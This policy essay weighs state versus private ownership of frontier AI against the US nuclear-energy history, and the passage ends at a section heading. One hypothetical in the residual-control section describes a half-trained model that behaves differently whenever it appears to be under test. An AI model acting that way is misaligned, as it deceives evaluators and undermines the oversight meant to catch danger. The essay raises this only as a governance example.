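# State or private ownership of frontier AI, judged by the nuclear and space precedents

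## What is owned in frontier AI, and by whom

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time, and the work of building them. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do that work. Earlier technologies of great military importance began under government control. The US government built the first atomic bombs, Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly in 1946, and the first large space programmes were public. That history is one reason researchers and policymakers disagree about whether frontier AI should stay privately owned, and on what terms.

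Frontier AI consists of machines, files, skilled people and contracts. Different pieces have different owners, so a government that acquired one would not necessarily get the others.

### From chips to revenue

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function containing a vast quantity of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, a program feeds the network enormous amounts of text. The network predicts each fragment from the fragments before it, and the program adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. Doing this trillions of times takes many thousands of specialised chips, working together for weeks or months. Engineers then train the model further by rewarding it for solving problems, following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and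 enough computers can run the model. The developer, the company or body that trained the model, earns its money by running it for customers.

Compute, meaning chips and data centres, is the most tangible part of frontier AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data miss some owners. Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own little compute and depend almost entirely on these five companies, Epoch AI found. Both have shown interest in owning more, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions presumably work mostly on their parent companies' machines, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google has the strongest position, with around a quarter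 of all the AI compute sold since 2022. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three quarters of that to chips Google designed.

Renting on this scale is expensive. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Of the $8.9 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026, most went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). A new owner that only ran existing models would therefore spend far less than one that tried to stay at the frontier.

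Model weights are very expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy, and a thief can take them without depriving the owner of anything except exclusivity. Owning weights is therefore valuable only as long as the owner can keep others from getting copies. The rights to them can also be divided. Chambers reports in *OpenAI restructures as public-benefit corporation and extends Microsoft partnership* that, under terms the two companies agreed in October 2025, Microsoft kept intellectual property rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 while owning only about 27% of the company. The two firms renegotiated their deal in April 2026.

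A frontier developer also has knowledge of how to train the next model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the security of model weights and the security of "algorithmic secrets" as separate problems. This makes sense because stolen weights let a rival run the current model, while stolen methods help it build later ones. A company can patent a method, which means publishing it in return for a temporary exclusive right, or keep it as a trade secret, which the law protects only as long as it stays secret. Much of the know-how exists only in the minds of employees, whom nobody can own. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. A government could therefore buy a developer, including its weights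 and patents, and then lose the researchers who knew how to build the next model.

Some of the revenue from frontier AI goes to companies other than the developer. Customers who reach Anthropic's models through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts accounted for about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the cloud company keeps a fee on each sale (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, citing Anthropic's prospectus). OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

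### Who owns the leading developers

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The company and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company, Anthropic (2026) announced. At the same time, it sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, Lichtenberg reports, and Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all, though a 12% cap on its stake currently prevents this.

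OpenAI still raises its money privately, and its most recent round reportedly brought in $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). The company began as a nonprofit and reorganised in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the holdings at that date: 26% for the OpenAI Foundation, which is the original nonprofit under a new name, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for employees and other investors. Those percentages are now out of date because Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank committed $110 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Once all of it has arrived, that investment buys about 13% of the company and reduces everyone else's percentage accordingly. It hardly reduces the value of the Foundation's holding, which a tax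 filing put at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including rights to further shares, according to a *New York Times* report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

Some of the investors in frontier AI companies are also their suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and each also sells them computing power or chips. Google supplies Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. Google's own models, like Meta's, come from divisions of a much larger listed company, so an investor cannot buy a share in the AI work alone. A government that wanted to own only that work would have to separate it from a business that also runs a search engine or a social network.

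### Ownership and control

A share normally gives its holder two things, a claim on profits and a vote. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have pulled these apart.

At Anthropic, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost every matter and no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees, holds a second special share that lets it elect a majority of the board. The shares on sale to the public can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote in total, however many are issued. These details come from Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Amazon's and Google's stakes have no vote. A government could therefore buy every Anthropic share on the stock exchange and still lose a shareholders' vote. If most of the founders cannot agree, their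 share follows the public vote, and it lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

OpenAI reached a similar result with a different structure. OpenAI says the Foundation appoints every director of the operating company and can replace any of them at any time. In October 2025, Microsoft held a slightly larger stake than the Foundation but did not have this power.

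Legal control can be weaker than it looks on paper. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computers. It also warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies may put their own needs first when compute is short. A supplier with no votes can still have considerable influence over a company that has no other way to train its models, but it has to bargain for what it wants and has no right to make the company's decisions.

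The most important right for frontier AI is residual control, the economists' term for the right to decide whatever no law or contract has settled in advance. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, who developed the idea in the 1980s, identified ownership with this right because nobody can write a contract for every eventuality. Suppose that two months into a training run, a developer's researchers notice that the half-trained model behaves differently whenever it appears to be under test. No statute or agreement covers the case. Stopping would waste a great deal of rented computing time, but continuing might produce something dangerous. At Anthropic the managers would decide, and above them a board whose majority the trust elects. Amazon, with a seventh of the shares, would have no vote, and a federal regulator would have no say unless Congress had already given it the power.

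### Three arrangements

Proposals for the ownership of frontier AI come down to three arrangements, and they differ mainly in who would make that decision.

Under a state monopoly, only the state may own and carry on the activity, even if contractors do the daily work. Officials would decide whether a training run continues, and a hired company would carry out their decision. Barnett and Scher describe one version, a "US National Project", in which the government races to build advanced systems and to establish control over AI development worldwide. A state monopoly would not have to race, since a government could own the whole field and move slowly.

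Under licensed private development, companies keep ownership but need a government permit, with conditions attached, to do the work legally. They keep residual control except where the conditions limit it. A licence might require a developer to stop and report after certain test results, or let the regulator suspend a training run. This goes well beyond what Barnett and Scher call "Light-Touch", private development with little government intervention, which in May 2025 they considered similar to the existing situation.

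A public-private arrangement is any in which the state and firms share ownership, funding, risk or operation. This broad category includes government shareholdings, purchase contracts and jointly run projects, and the terms of each arrangement determine who has the authority to halt a training run. For example, a state that owned a tenth of a company in non-voting shares would have as little say in its decisions as Amazon has in Anthropic's.

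Barnett and Scher prefer none of these. They want governments to create the means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually to use them. A halt is a decision about whether to build such AI, and a government could impose it on a public or private owner.

Nationalisation can mean either that a government takes over existing companies or that a legislature reserves a field to the state and forbids everyone else to enter it. A government that takes over companies normally has to pay for them, and it inherits their customers, contracts and debts. Reserving a field is easiest while the field is nearly empty, as atomic energy was in 1946, when the government already owned almost everything important in it. Frontier AI is crowded, and a law reserving it to the state now would end the main business of companies worth more than a trillion dollars each, so the question of payment would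 arise here too. Taking over a single developer would leave its rivals free to carry on, and the government might get less than it expected. With Anthropic, it would get the weights and trade secrets, but also about $231 billion of spending commitments to Google and Amazon, and not many chips.

### Two precedents and five tests

Barnett and Scher list among their open questions how private firms have usually developed technology for national security, and what can be learned from existing partnerships between state and industry. Nuclear energy and spaceflight are the usual precedents. Both required capital on a national scale, and in both the same knowledge served weapons and civilian industry. In both, the US government started as the owner and later let private firms in, partly by licensing them and partly by buying from them. Because ownership changed while the technology stayed recognisably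 the same, each case allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Frontier AI would move the other way, from private to public ownership, which is itself a reason to treat the parallel with care.

Five tests distinguish the arrangements: safety, security, speed, cost and accountability. Safety is whether the arrangement prevents accidents and harmful uses, and whether somebody can stop a dangerous project in time. Security is whether it protects both the weights and the methods behind them from theft, and an arrangement may protect one better than the other. Speed and cost belong together because a state or a company can often spend more to move faster, and it matters whose money it spends. Accountability is whether outsiders can find out what the owner did and hold someone responsible through courts, elections or the press. It is hard to combine with security, because the secrecy that helps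 prevent theft also makes it harder for auditors and journalists to see what the owner is doing.

The last test, concentration of power, can conflict sharply with the others. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of misuse by malicious actors as low under a national project and high under light-touch private development, because a central project can limit who gets hold of the technology. They rate the danger of harmful political conditions becoming permanent, such as a stable authoritarian regime, as high under a national project and moderate under private development. They rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high under both. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who consider both courses unacceptably dangerous. Private ownership does not disperse power very far either, because five companies own most of the world's AI compute and some of them also hold large stakes in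 the developers that rent it.

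## The 1946 state monopoly on atomic energy

A year after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Congress made atomic energy a state monopoly. President Harry Truman signed the law on 1 August 1946. At the end of that year a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the bombs, the plants that made the explosive material for them, and the material itself. The law banned private ownership of such plants and of the material they made.

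Because of the physics, Congress could control the whole technology by controlling a few factories. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. A bomb needs either uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7%, or plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. Separating uranium-235 from uranium-238, which is chemically identical, took some of the largest factories in the world. Plutonium had to be made in reactors, which turn a little uranium-238 into plutonium, and then extracted in chemical plants.

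### Most of it was public already

President Franklin Roosevelt assigned the War Department to build the atomic bomb in October 1941, as Meade recounts in *Presidential Executive Order 9816*. The Army's Manhattan Project built it with about $2 billion in federal money. The Army bought the land and paid for the plants, then hired companies to build and run them. DuPont, a chemical company, built the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee.

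Section 9 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* required the president to transfer property from one part of the government to another. Truman's *Executive Order 9816* (1946) covered "all interests owned by the United States or any Government agency" in atomic weapons, materials and plants. The government owned seven of the eight principal installations listed in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Initial Report of the Commission* (1947). At the eighth, the University of California's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, it owned only certain buildings and equipment.

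The Act expropriated very little. The private property in the field was mainly patents and uranium ore, and Congress promised "just compensation" for whatever the Commission took. An owner who thought the Commission's figure too low could accept half of it and sue for more. No private company was making plutonium or enriched uranium on its own account, so none lost a business, though the Act closed the field to newcomers.

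### Soldiers or civilians

Congress argued mostly about which part of the state would control atomic energy. War Department lawyers drafted a bill that Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. The bill would have put atomic energy under part-time commissioners, with a powerful administrator and deputy who could both be military officers. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb objected. They expected the officers to dominate the part-time commissioners, and they disliked the penalties of up to ten years in prison for breaching secrecy.

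That December, Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced an alternative bill that called for full-time commissioners, barred serving officers from the commission, and allowed much more openness about research. He presented the choice as one between military and civilian control, which was a little unfair because the May-Johnson bill also provided for civilian control, but it worked. Congress, and eventually Truman, rejected the Army's bill because they thought it gave the military too much power, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry on the historical website The President and the Bomb.

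In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told senators that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had passed information about the project to Soviet agents. Senators then toughened the bill's section on information and changed its title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The final Act set death as the maximum penalty for disclosing secrets. It gave the scientists the civilian commission they wanted, but its secrecy rules were much harsher than the ones they had campaigned against.

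The armed forces kept some influence through a Military Liaison Committee, which could take its objections to the Secretary of War or of the Navy. If either agreed, the president made the final decision. The president also decided every year how much fissionable material the Commission would make, and had to consent to the production of weapons. Civilian custody of the bombs depended more on the president's choice than on the statute. Under Truman, the Commission kept almost the entire stockpile because officials feared that the military might use the bombs prematurely. The President and the Bomb describes how the military obtained nearly all of them under Dwight Eisenhower and his successors, although Congress had not substantially changed this part of the law.

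### What the Act reserved

Section 4 made the Commission "exclusive owner of all facilities for the production of fissionable material". Fissionable material meant plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the Commission found able to sustain a chain reaction. The only exception was research equipment that could not make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Anyone who owned a production facility illegally faced up to five years in prison.

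Section 5 gave the Commission title to all fissionable material, including any that a private researcher might lawfully make. Hospitals and universities could borrow it, but only in amounts too small for a bomb. The Commission could take it back from a borrower who ignored its safety standards or used it for an undeclared purpose. Miners could still own uranium ore, but they needed a licence to sell or transfer it once it had left the ground.

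Section 7 governed private use of atomic energy. When the Commission judged that an industrial use had become practical, it had to report to the president on the likely social, economic and international effects, and the president then sent the report to Congress. The Commission could issue a licence only after Congress had been in session for a further 90 days. Licences lasted for a limited period and could be revoked at any time. The Commission also had to refuse or restrict licences that might help a company to monopolise the field.

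Another condition, probably the decisive one for electricity, barred licences for any activity outside research that produced fissionable material along the way. A reactor fuelled with ordinary uranium makes plutonium as it runs, so a private power station of that kind could not be licensed, whatever the Commission reported. Utilities could buy surplus energy from the Commission's own reactors.

Section 10 created a category of secret information called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data was secret from the moment it existed, whoever produced it. A private chemist who thought of a better way to enrich uranium would have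 held Restricted Data immediately, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret". Disclosing it with reason to believe that it would help a foreign nation carried up to ten years in prison. Death or life imprisonment was possible only if the offender intended to injure the United States and the jury recommended the sentence.

Section 11 extended the monopoly to inventions. It revoked, with compensation, patents useful solely for making fissionable material or weapons, and required inventors to report new discoveries of this kind within 60 days. Patents on peaceful uses remained valid, but the Commission could allow itself and its licensees to use them for a reasonable royalty, and no court could order a licensed user to stop.

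### Companies ran the plants

When the Army handed over, it had more than 5,000 people working directly on the project, soldiers included. Its contractors had more than 50,000. The Commission's first report names the operators of the main sites:

| Site and work | Operator in January 1947 |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee: uranium-235, electromagnetic plant | Tennessee Eastman |
| Oak Ridge: uranium-235, gaseous diffusion plant | Carbide and Carbon Chemicals |
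| Oak Ridge: general nuclear research | Monsanto |
| Hanford, Washington: plutonium | General Electric |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico: weapons research | University of California |
| Argonne, Chicago: nuclear research | University of Chicago |

The Army had begun using contractors because the government lacked the physicists and engineers it needed. Congress deliberately kept this system. The Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025) quotes a 1946 Senate report in which the committee hoped to reconcile "Government monopoly" with the country's free-enterprise tradition by hiring companies to manage public plants. The department inherited those plants and still uses this system.

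Under the Act, operators had to accept frequent inspections, follow the Commission's safety and security rules, and ask permission before subcontracting. In 1951 the Commission compared the relationship to that between an industrial company and its branch offices. The Commission set the objectives, and the contractor supplied the management and technical skill. The Commission also reserved whatever power of control and supervision it might find necessary, so it kept residual control and could overrule General Electric, its contractor at Hanford.

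How often it did so is a separate question. In a 1982 tax case that the Department of Energy guide also quotes, the Supreme Court found that the contractors had "substantial autonomy" in their operations and purchasing. In practice, state operation meant that the government decided what to make and how much, paid for it and bore the losses, while companies and universities did the production work. Civil servants hardly tried to run such plants themselves, so the American nuclear record offers little evidence on whether they could have done so.

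### Bombs, spies and allies

The monopoly achieved its main purpose, which was to produce nuclear weapons. By declassified official counts, the United States had 13 nuclear weapons in 1947 and about 1,700 in 1954, and it first exploded a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, in 1952. State ownership let the government expand production without bargaining with a plant's owner, but it probably explains less of the growth than funding and fear of the Soviet Union do. Output was tiny in the monopoly's first year, and most of the growth came after the first Soviet test. Even if private firms had owned the plants, the state would have been their only lawful customer.

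Secrecy also slowed development of the hydrogen bomb. The Commission considered its early work too secret to share even with its own Military Liaison Committee, so for several years the armed forces did not press for the weapon.

Security was much worse. The most damaging thefts took place during the war, from fenced sites under Army guard. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, an American machinist there, passed on sketches. Both men were authorized to be there. State ownership kept out competitors and outside thieves, but it did little to stop trusted employees who wanted to help another country.

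The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the plutonium bomb in August 1949. Historians of the Soviet project generally think that spying saved it a year or two. Otherwise, the bomb was the work of capable Soviet physicists who had a state's resources and knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. Little of this can be blamed on the 1946 Act, since the main theft happened before it passed. The Act did bar contractors from giving anyone access to Restricted Data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had investigated that person. The rule could not stop Fuchs, who had returned to Britain in 1946 and continued to pass information until 1949.

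The break with Britain and Canada is much easier to attribute to the Act. Both countries had contributed scientists to the Manhattan Project, and Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed in 1943 and 1944 to co-operate. The Senate had never seen the 1943 agreement, and McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if it had. Section 10 forbade exchanges with other nations about industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked, and the penalties for disclosing Restricted Data prevented other exchanges. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952, and full co-operation resumed only in 1958. Britain might well have wanted its own bomb anyway, but the Act removed its main reason to wait. The secrecy rules caused the damage, since the government could have owned every plant and still shared information with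 its allies.

### Keeping knowledge secret by law

The first serious court test of Restricted Data came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with an economics degree and five undergraduate courses in science, had worked out the main principle of the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine. He had no security clearance and had never had access to classified weapons documents. He read public sources, toured weapons plants and interviewed employees, usually telling them who he was and what he was doing. His editors wanted to show that nuclear secrecy protected the government from debate but did not protect the country. They asked the Department of Energy to check a draft, and the department went to court.

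In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts of Morland's article. American courts almost never forbid publication in advance, and by Warren's own account this was the first order of its kind. He accepted that Morland had not written a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would still need a large industry and a team of gifted scientists. But he thought the article might save a medium-sized nation time by steering it away from dead ends, and that time mattered with weapons of this kind. He reasoned that a wrong ruling against the magazine would damage free speech but a later court could correct it, while nobody could correct an error that led to nuclear war.

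The defence had good evidence against the claim that this was a secret. A physicist at Argonne swore that any competent colleague could derive the same ideas from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a report with detailed information on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government replied that somebody had declassified it by mistake, and Warren agreed that a mistake did not make the contents public. The lawsuit also gave information away, since any reader could infer from the government's reaction that Morland was substantially right.

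In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter in which Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who researched nuclear weapons as a hobby, described a similar design. The Justice Department dropped its case the next day, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) only dismisses the case, so no higher court has decided whether Congress may make a private citizen's own conclusions secret. Warren's opinion can still be cited as a precedent, as Parker (2009) points out in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

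The order held for about six months. On this evidence, a secrecy law works best on people who have signed contracts and hold clearances they could lose. It can delay an outsider, but it fails once several people can reach the same answer independently. The scarcity of materials and industrial capacity was probably the more durable barrier. Only five countries had hydrogen bombs in 1979, 26 years after the first American one, and no country is known to have built one with Morland's help.

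### Safety, waste and scrutiny

The Atomic Energy Commission had to produce plutonium quickly and also write the safety rules for producing it. No outside regulator could shut down a plant. In December 1949, operators at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in a secret experiment, and people living nearby learned of it only in 1986.

The cost of cleaning up nuclear waste is still growing. *DOE Contracting* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress, reports that the Department of Energy is cleaning up 15 sites contaminated by decades of weapons production and nuclear research. The department estimates that the remaining work could last until 2100 and cost between $641 billion and $840 billion. These figures cover much more than the years from 1946 to 1954, since the state kept its monopoly on making weapons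 after it readmitted private firms to nuclear power. Any owner making plutonium as fast as the state did, with the chemistry of the 1940s, would have left dangerous waste. But under the monopoly, the state also inspected itself in secret and could leave the cost of cleanup to later taxpayers.

Contractor operation still makes supervision harder, even though there is much less secrecy now. The government owns the sites, but the department expects its contractors to find and report their own failures, so much of what it knows comes from the companies it is supposed to be checking. The GAO found that at Hanford, where officials had rated this system effective, the contractor improperly closed and poorly documented nearly 40% of a sample of its most serious issues. A 2024 review across nine sites concluded that contractors had mishandled a quarter of some 4,000 issues.

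To oversee the Commission, Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber and no more than five of the nine from one party. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so a small group of legislators could learn a good deal that voters, journalists and most of Congress could not. The Act even allowed Congress to set aside money that the Commission could account for simply by certifying that it had spent it.

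The monopoly also gave the Commission unusual power over individuals, because a scientist without its approval could not work with Restricted Data for any employer. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, chaired the advisory committee that in 1949 advised against rushing to build the hydrogen bomb. The Commission withdrew his clearance in 1954, after hearings in which that advice counted against him. Secrecy had prevented him from explaining his technical reasons in public. McMahon's supporters had divided power between civilians and soldiers and between the president and Congress, but they had done much less to protect people outside the government or an insider who gave unwelcome advice.

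### No private power stations

No company built a nuclear power station under the 1946 Act. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), Walker and Wellock, historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, describe how the limits on information held back commercial work. A utility could hardly judge whether a reactor would be profitable if its engineers were not allowed to learn how reactors worked. At hearings in 1953, companies told Congress that they could make progress only if it relaxed the limits.

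Low demand and cheaper fuels also held back private nuclear power, in addition to the monopoly. Forecasters in the early 1950s expected nuclear power to matter eventually but saw no immediate need for it, and coal and oil were certain to be much cheaper at first. When Congress opened the field to private firms in 1954, few utilities hurried to enter. By August 1955, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants, which pleased and rather surprised the Commission, according to Walker and Wellock. Most of the others were interested but wary of the cost, the unanswered engineering questions and the chance of an accident.

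Soviet and British experience casts doubt on the argument that state ownership was to blame. The Soviet Union connected a small state-owned reactor to its electricity grid in June 1954, and Britain opened a much larger state-owned station in 1956. A government that wanted nuclear electricity could evidently produce it under public ownership, but the American government had put bombs first. The 1946 Act probably deprived American companies of several years of practical experience, but they would have struggled to sell nuclear electricity at a profit in those years even if Congress had allowed it.

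## The partial return of nuclear power to private firms

Congress ended the government's monopoly on civilian nuclear technology in stages. It let companies own reactors in 1954 and nuclear fuel in 1964, and in 1998 the government sold its uranium enrichment business to investors. The government kept the weapons and the power to license throughout, and for 25 years it also promised to cover most of the cost of a serious reactor accident.

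### Private reactors, public fuel

According to Walker and Wellock, the United States had no urgent need for nuclear electricity in 1954, and Congress acted mainly to keep the country's lead in nuclear technology and the prestige that came with it. Britain was making progress, and the Soviet Union might overtake the United States. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned in 1953 that countries short of power would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race". Officials also wanted to show that nuclear energy had uses besides increasingly terrible bombs.

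The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies build, own and operate reactors under licences lasting up to 40 years. The Atomic Energy Commission could not license a company under foreign control, or anyone whose activities it thought would harm national defence or public safety.

A utility could own its reactor and the electricity it generated, but the government owned the fuel and the plutonium the reactor produced. Section 52 gave the government title to all "special nuclear material", the new name for fissionable material, including any that private reactors might make in future. A utility borrowed its uranium from the Commission, normally for a fee. It handed over the plutonium, for which the Commission paid a price that it set and could guarantee for up to seven years.

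If Congress declared a war or national emergency, Section 108 allowed the Commission to suspend licences, send people into a private plant to recover the fuel, or order the plant to run. The Commission had to pay compensation for any damage. The state could therefore take back much of the owner's residual control without buying the plant.

Companies also got much of the information they had asked for. Data on producing energy from nuclear material was still Restricted Data, but a licensee's employees could see it once the Civil Service Commission had investigated them. The Act required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep reviewing what it could safely publish. By 1955, the Commission had released most of its literature on reactor technology, according to *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983). For a few years, the Commission could also require the owner of an important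 patent to license it to competitors for a royalty.

Licensing had two steps. A company first applied for a construction permit. The Commission's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the site and the design, and the commissioners decided. When the plant was complete, the company applied for a licence to load fuel and operate. The first step did not require a full safety case, because designs were changing quickly and engineers might solve a problem during construction. The commissioners only had to find "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of the general type proposed could run at that site without undue risk. Companies complained to Congress that they could spend a fortune on a reactor and then not get permission to use it, but Congress did not change the procedure.

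The Act required the Commission to promote the nuclear industry and regulate its safety, in addition to its weapons work. Commissioners knew that an accident could destroy the industry, but they also worried about discouraging investors. In 1955, Commissioner Willard Libby called unnecessary regulation "our great hazard".

### Paying companies to start

In January 1955 the Commission offered help to companies willing to build trial power stations. It would do research for them in its national laboratories, pay fixed sums towards their own research, and lend them fuel free for seven years. The companies would pay for construction and all running costs except fuel. The fixed sums limited what the government could lose on research, and the companies bore the risk that a plant would cost more than expected.

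Of the five groups that had announced plans by August 1955, two wanted no government help, and three applied under the programme. Democrats on Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought this too slow. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield proposed that the government build six pilot stations itself, each with a different design. The Senate passed their bill, but the House stopped it by 203 votes to 191. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Commission, now had to prove his claim that industry would do the job faster.

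The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in late 1957. The government owned the reactor, and a private utility, Duquesne Light, operated it and owned the generating equipment. The reactor's technology came from the Navy's submarines. By 1962 six sizeable power reactors had started up, two of which companies had built without subsidy. Walker and Wellock count 14 in operation or under construction that year, none of them close to competing with coal.

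### The reactor near Detroit

The best evidence on the dual mandate comes from a licensing decision in 1956. The Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied that January to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor would breed fuel by converting uranium-238 into plutonium, producing about 1.2 times as much fissionable material as it consumed. Liquid sodium, which can burn in air and explode on contact with water, would carry away the heat.

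Nobody had built a breeder nearly this large. Six weeks before the application, during a risky experiment on the government's own small breeder in Idaho, an operator misunderstood an order and used the slow shutdown method. Part of the core melted within two seconds.

On 6 June the safeguards committee told the Commission that it had "insufficient information available at this time" to be confident that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. It doubted that enough would be known by the planned opening in 1959 or 1960, even if the Commission expanded its own research. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on fast reactors, was among its more optimistic members, but he still warned that new technologies always bring surprises, sometimes from trivial details. He said that the lack of a prototype was the one serious safety argument against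 a licence.

The Commission did not publish the letter or tell the Joint Committee about it, and its contents came out by accident. On 28 June the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, Clarence Cannon, complained to Strauss that private companies were making no progress. Strauss replied that the Detroit group had already spent $8 million and would break ground on 8 August, and that he planned to attend the ceremony. The Commission had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day Murray, who was asking for more research money, read the safeguards committee's conclusions aloud to the same legislators.

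Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, asked for the letter. The commissioners offered it on condition that he keep it confidential, and he sent it back. The commissioners refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. Their reason had some merit, since experts may write less candidly if they expect their advice to become public during a decision. But the governor was responsible for people living near the site, and he could not see the main expert assessment of the danger to them.

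The Commission's staff recommended approval after the company promised to run many of the tests the experts wanted. At the beginning of August the commissioners voted 3 to 1 for the permit, with Murray against. Harold Vance, one of the majority, said, "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," and explained that waiting for proper assurance might delay a very important programme. At his urging they put the word "conditional" in the permit, which they issued on 4 August, four days before the ceremony.

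The commissioners responded to the danger by tying the project to further experiments, so the safeguards committee's chairman told his colleagues that he did not think the Commission had gone against their advice. The experts disagreed about how soon the safety questions would be answered. Still, the doubts were real, and Vance explained the decision by saying that the programme could not wait. Walker and Wellock conclude that the Commission found it easier to assume that somebody would solve the safety problems than that somebody would build the reactors. An agency with no duty to promote nuclear power would have had much less reason to make the first assumption.

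Three trade unions challenged the permit, and an appeals court set it aside. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the Supreme Court restored it. The majority held that the Commission did not need to make a definite safety finding until the reactor was about to run. It reasoned that the company was building at its own risk and that the Commission could not legally consider the money already spent. Justice William Douglas, joined in dissent by Justice Hugo Black, thought this unrealistic. He argued that once a company had invested millions, the Commission would find it hard to refuse: "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

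Later experience mostly supports Douglas. Regulators have almost never refused an operating licence to a finished American reactor, though owners often changed or abandoned doubtful plants before regulators had to decide. The Detroit breeder started up in 1963. In October 1966 a piece of metal fitted as an extra precaution came loose and blocked the flow of sodium, and some of the fuel melted. Brooks had predicted this sort of surprise. The building held and nobody was hurt. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

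In 1957 Anderson got some reforms out of the affair. Congress gave the safeguards committee a legal basis, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor. His staff had also considered moving regulation to a separate agency, but advised against it for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. The Commission disliked the reforms but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill it badly wanted.

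### Who pays for an accident

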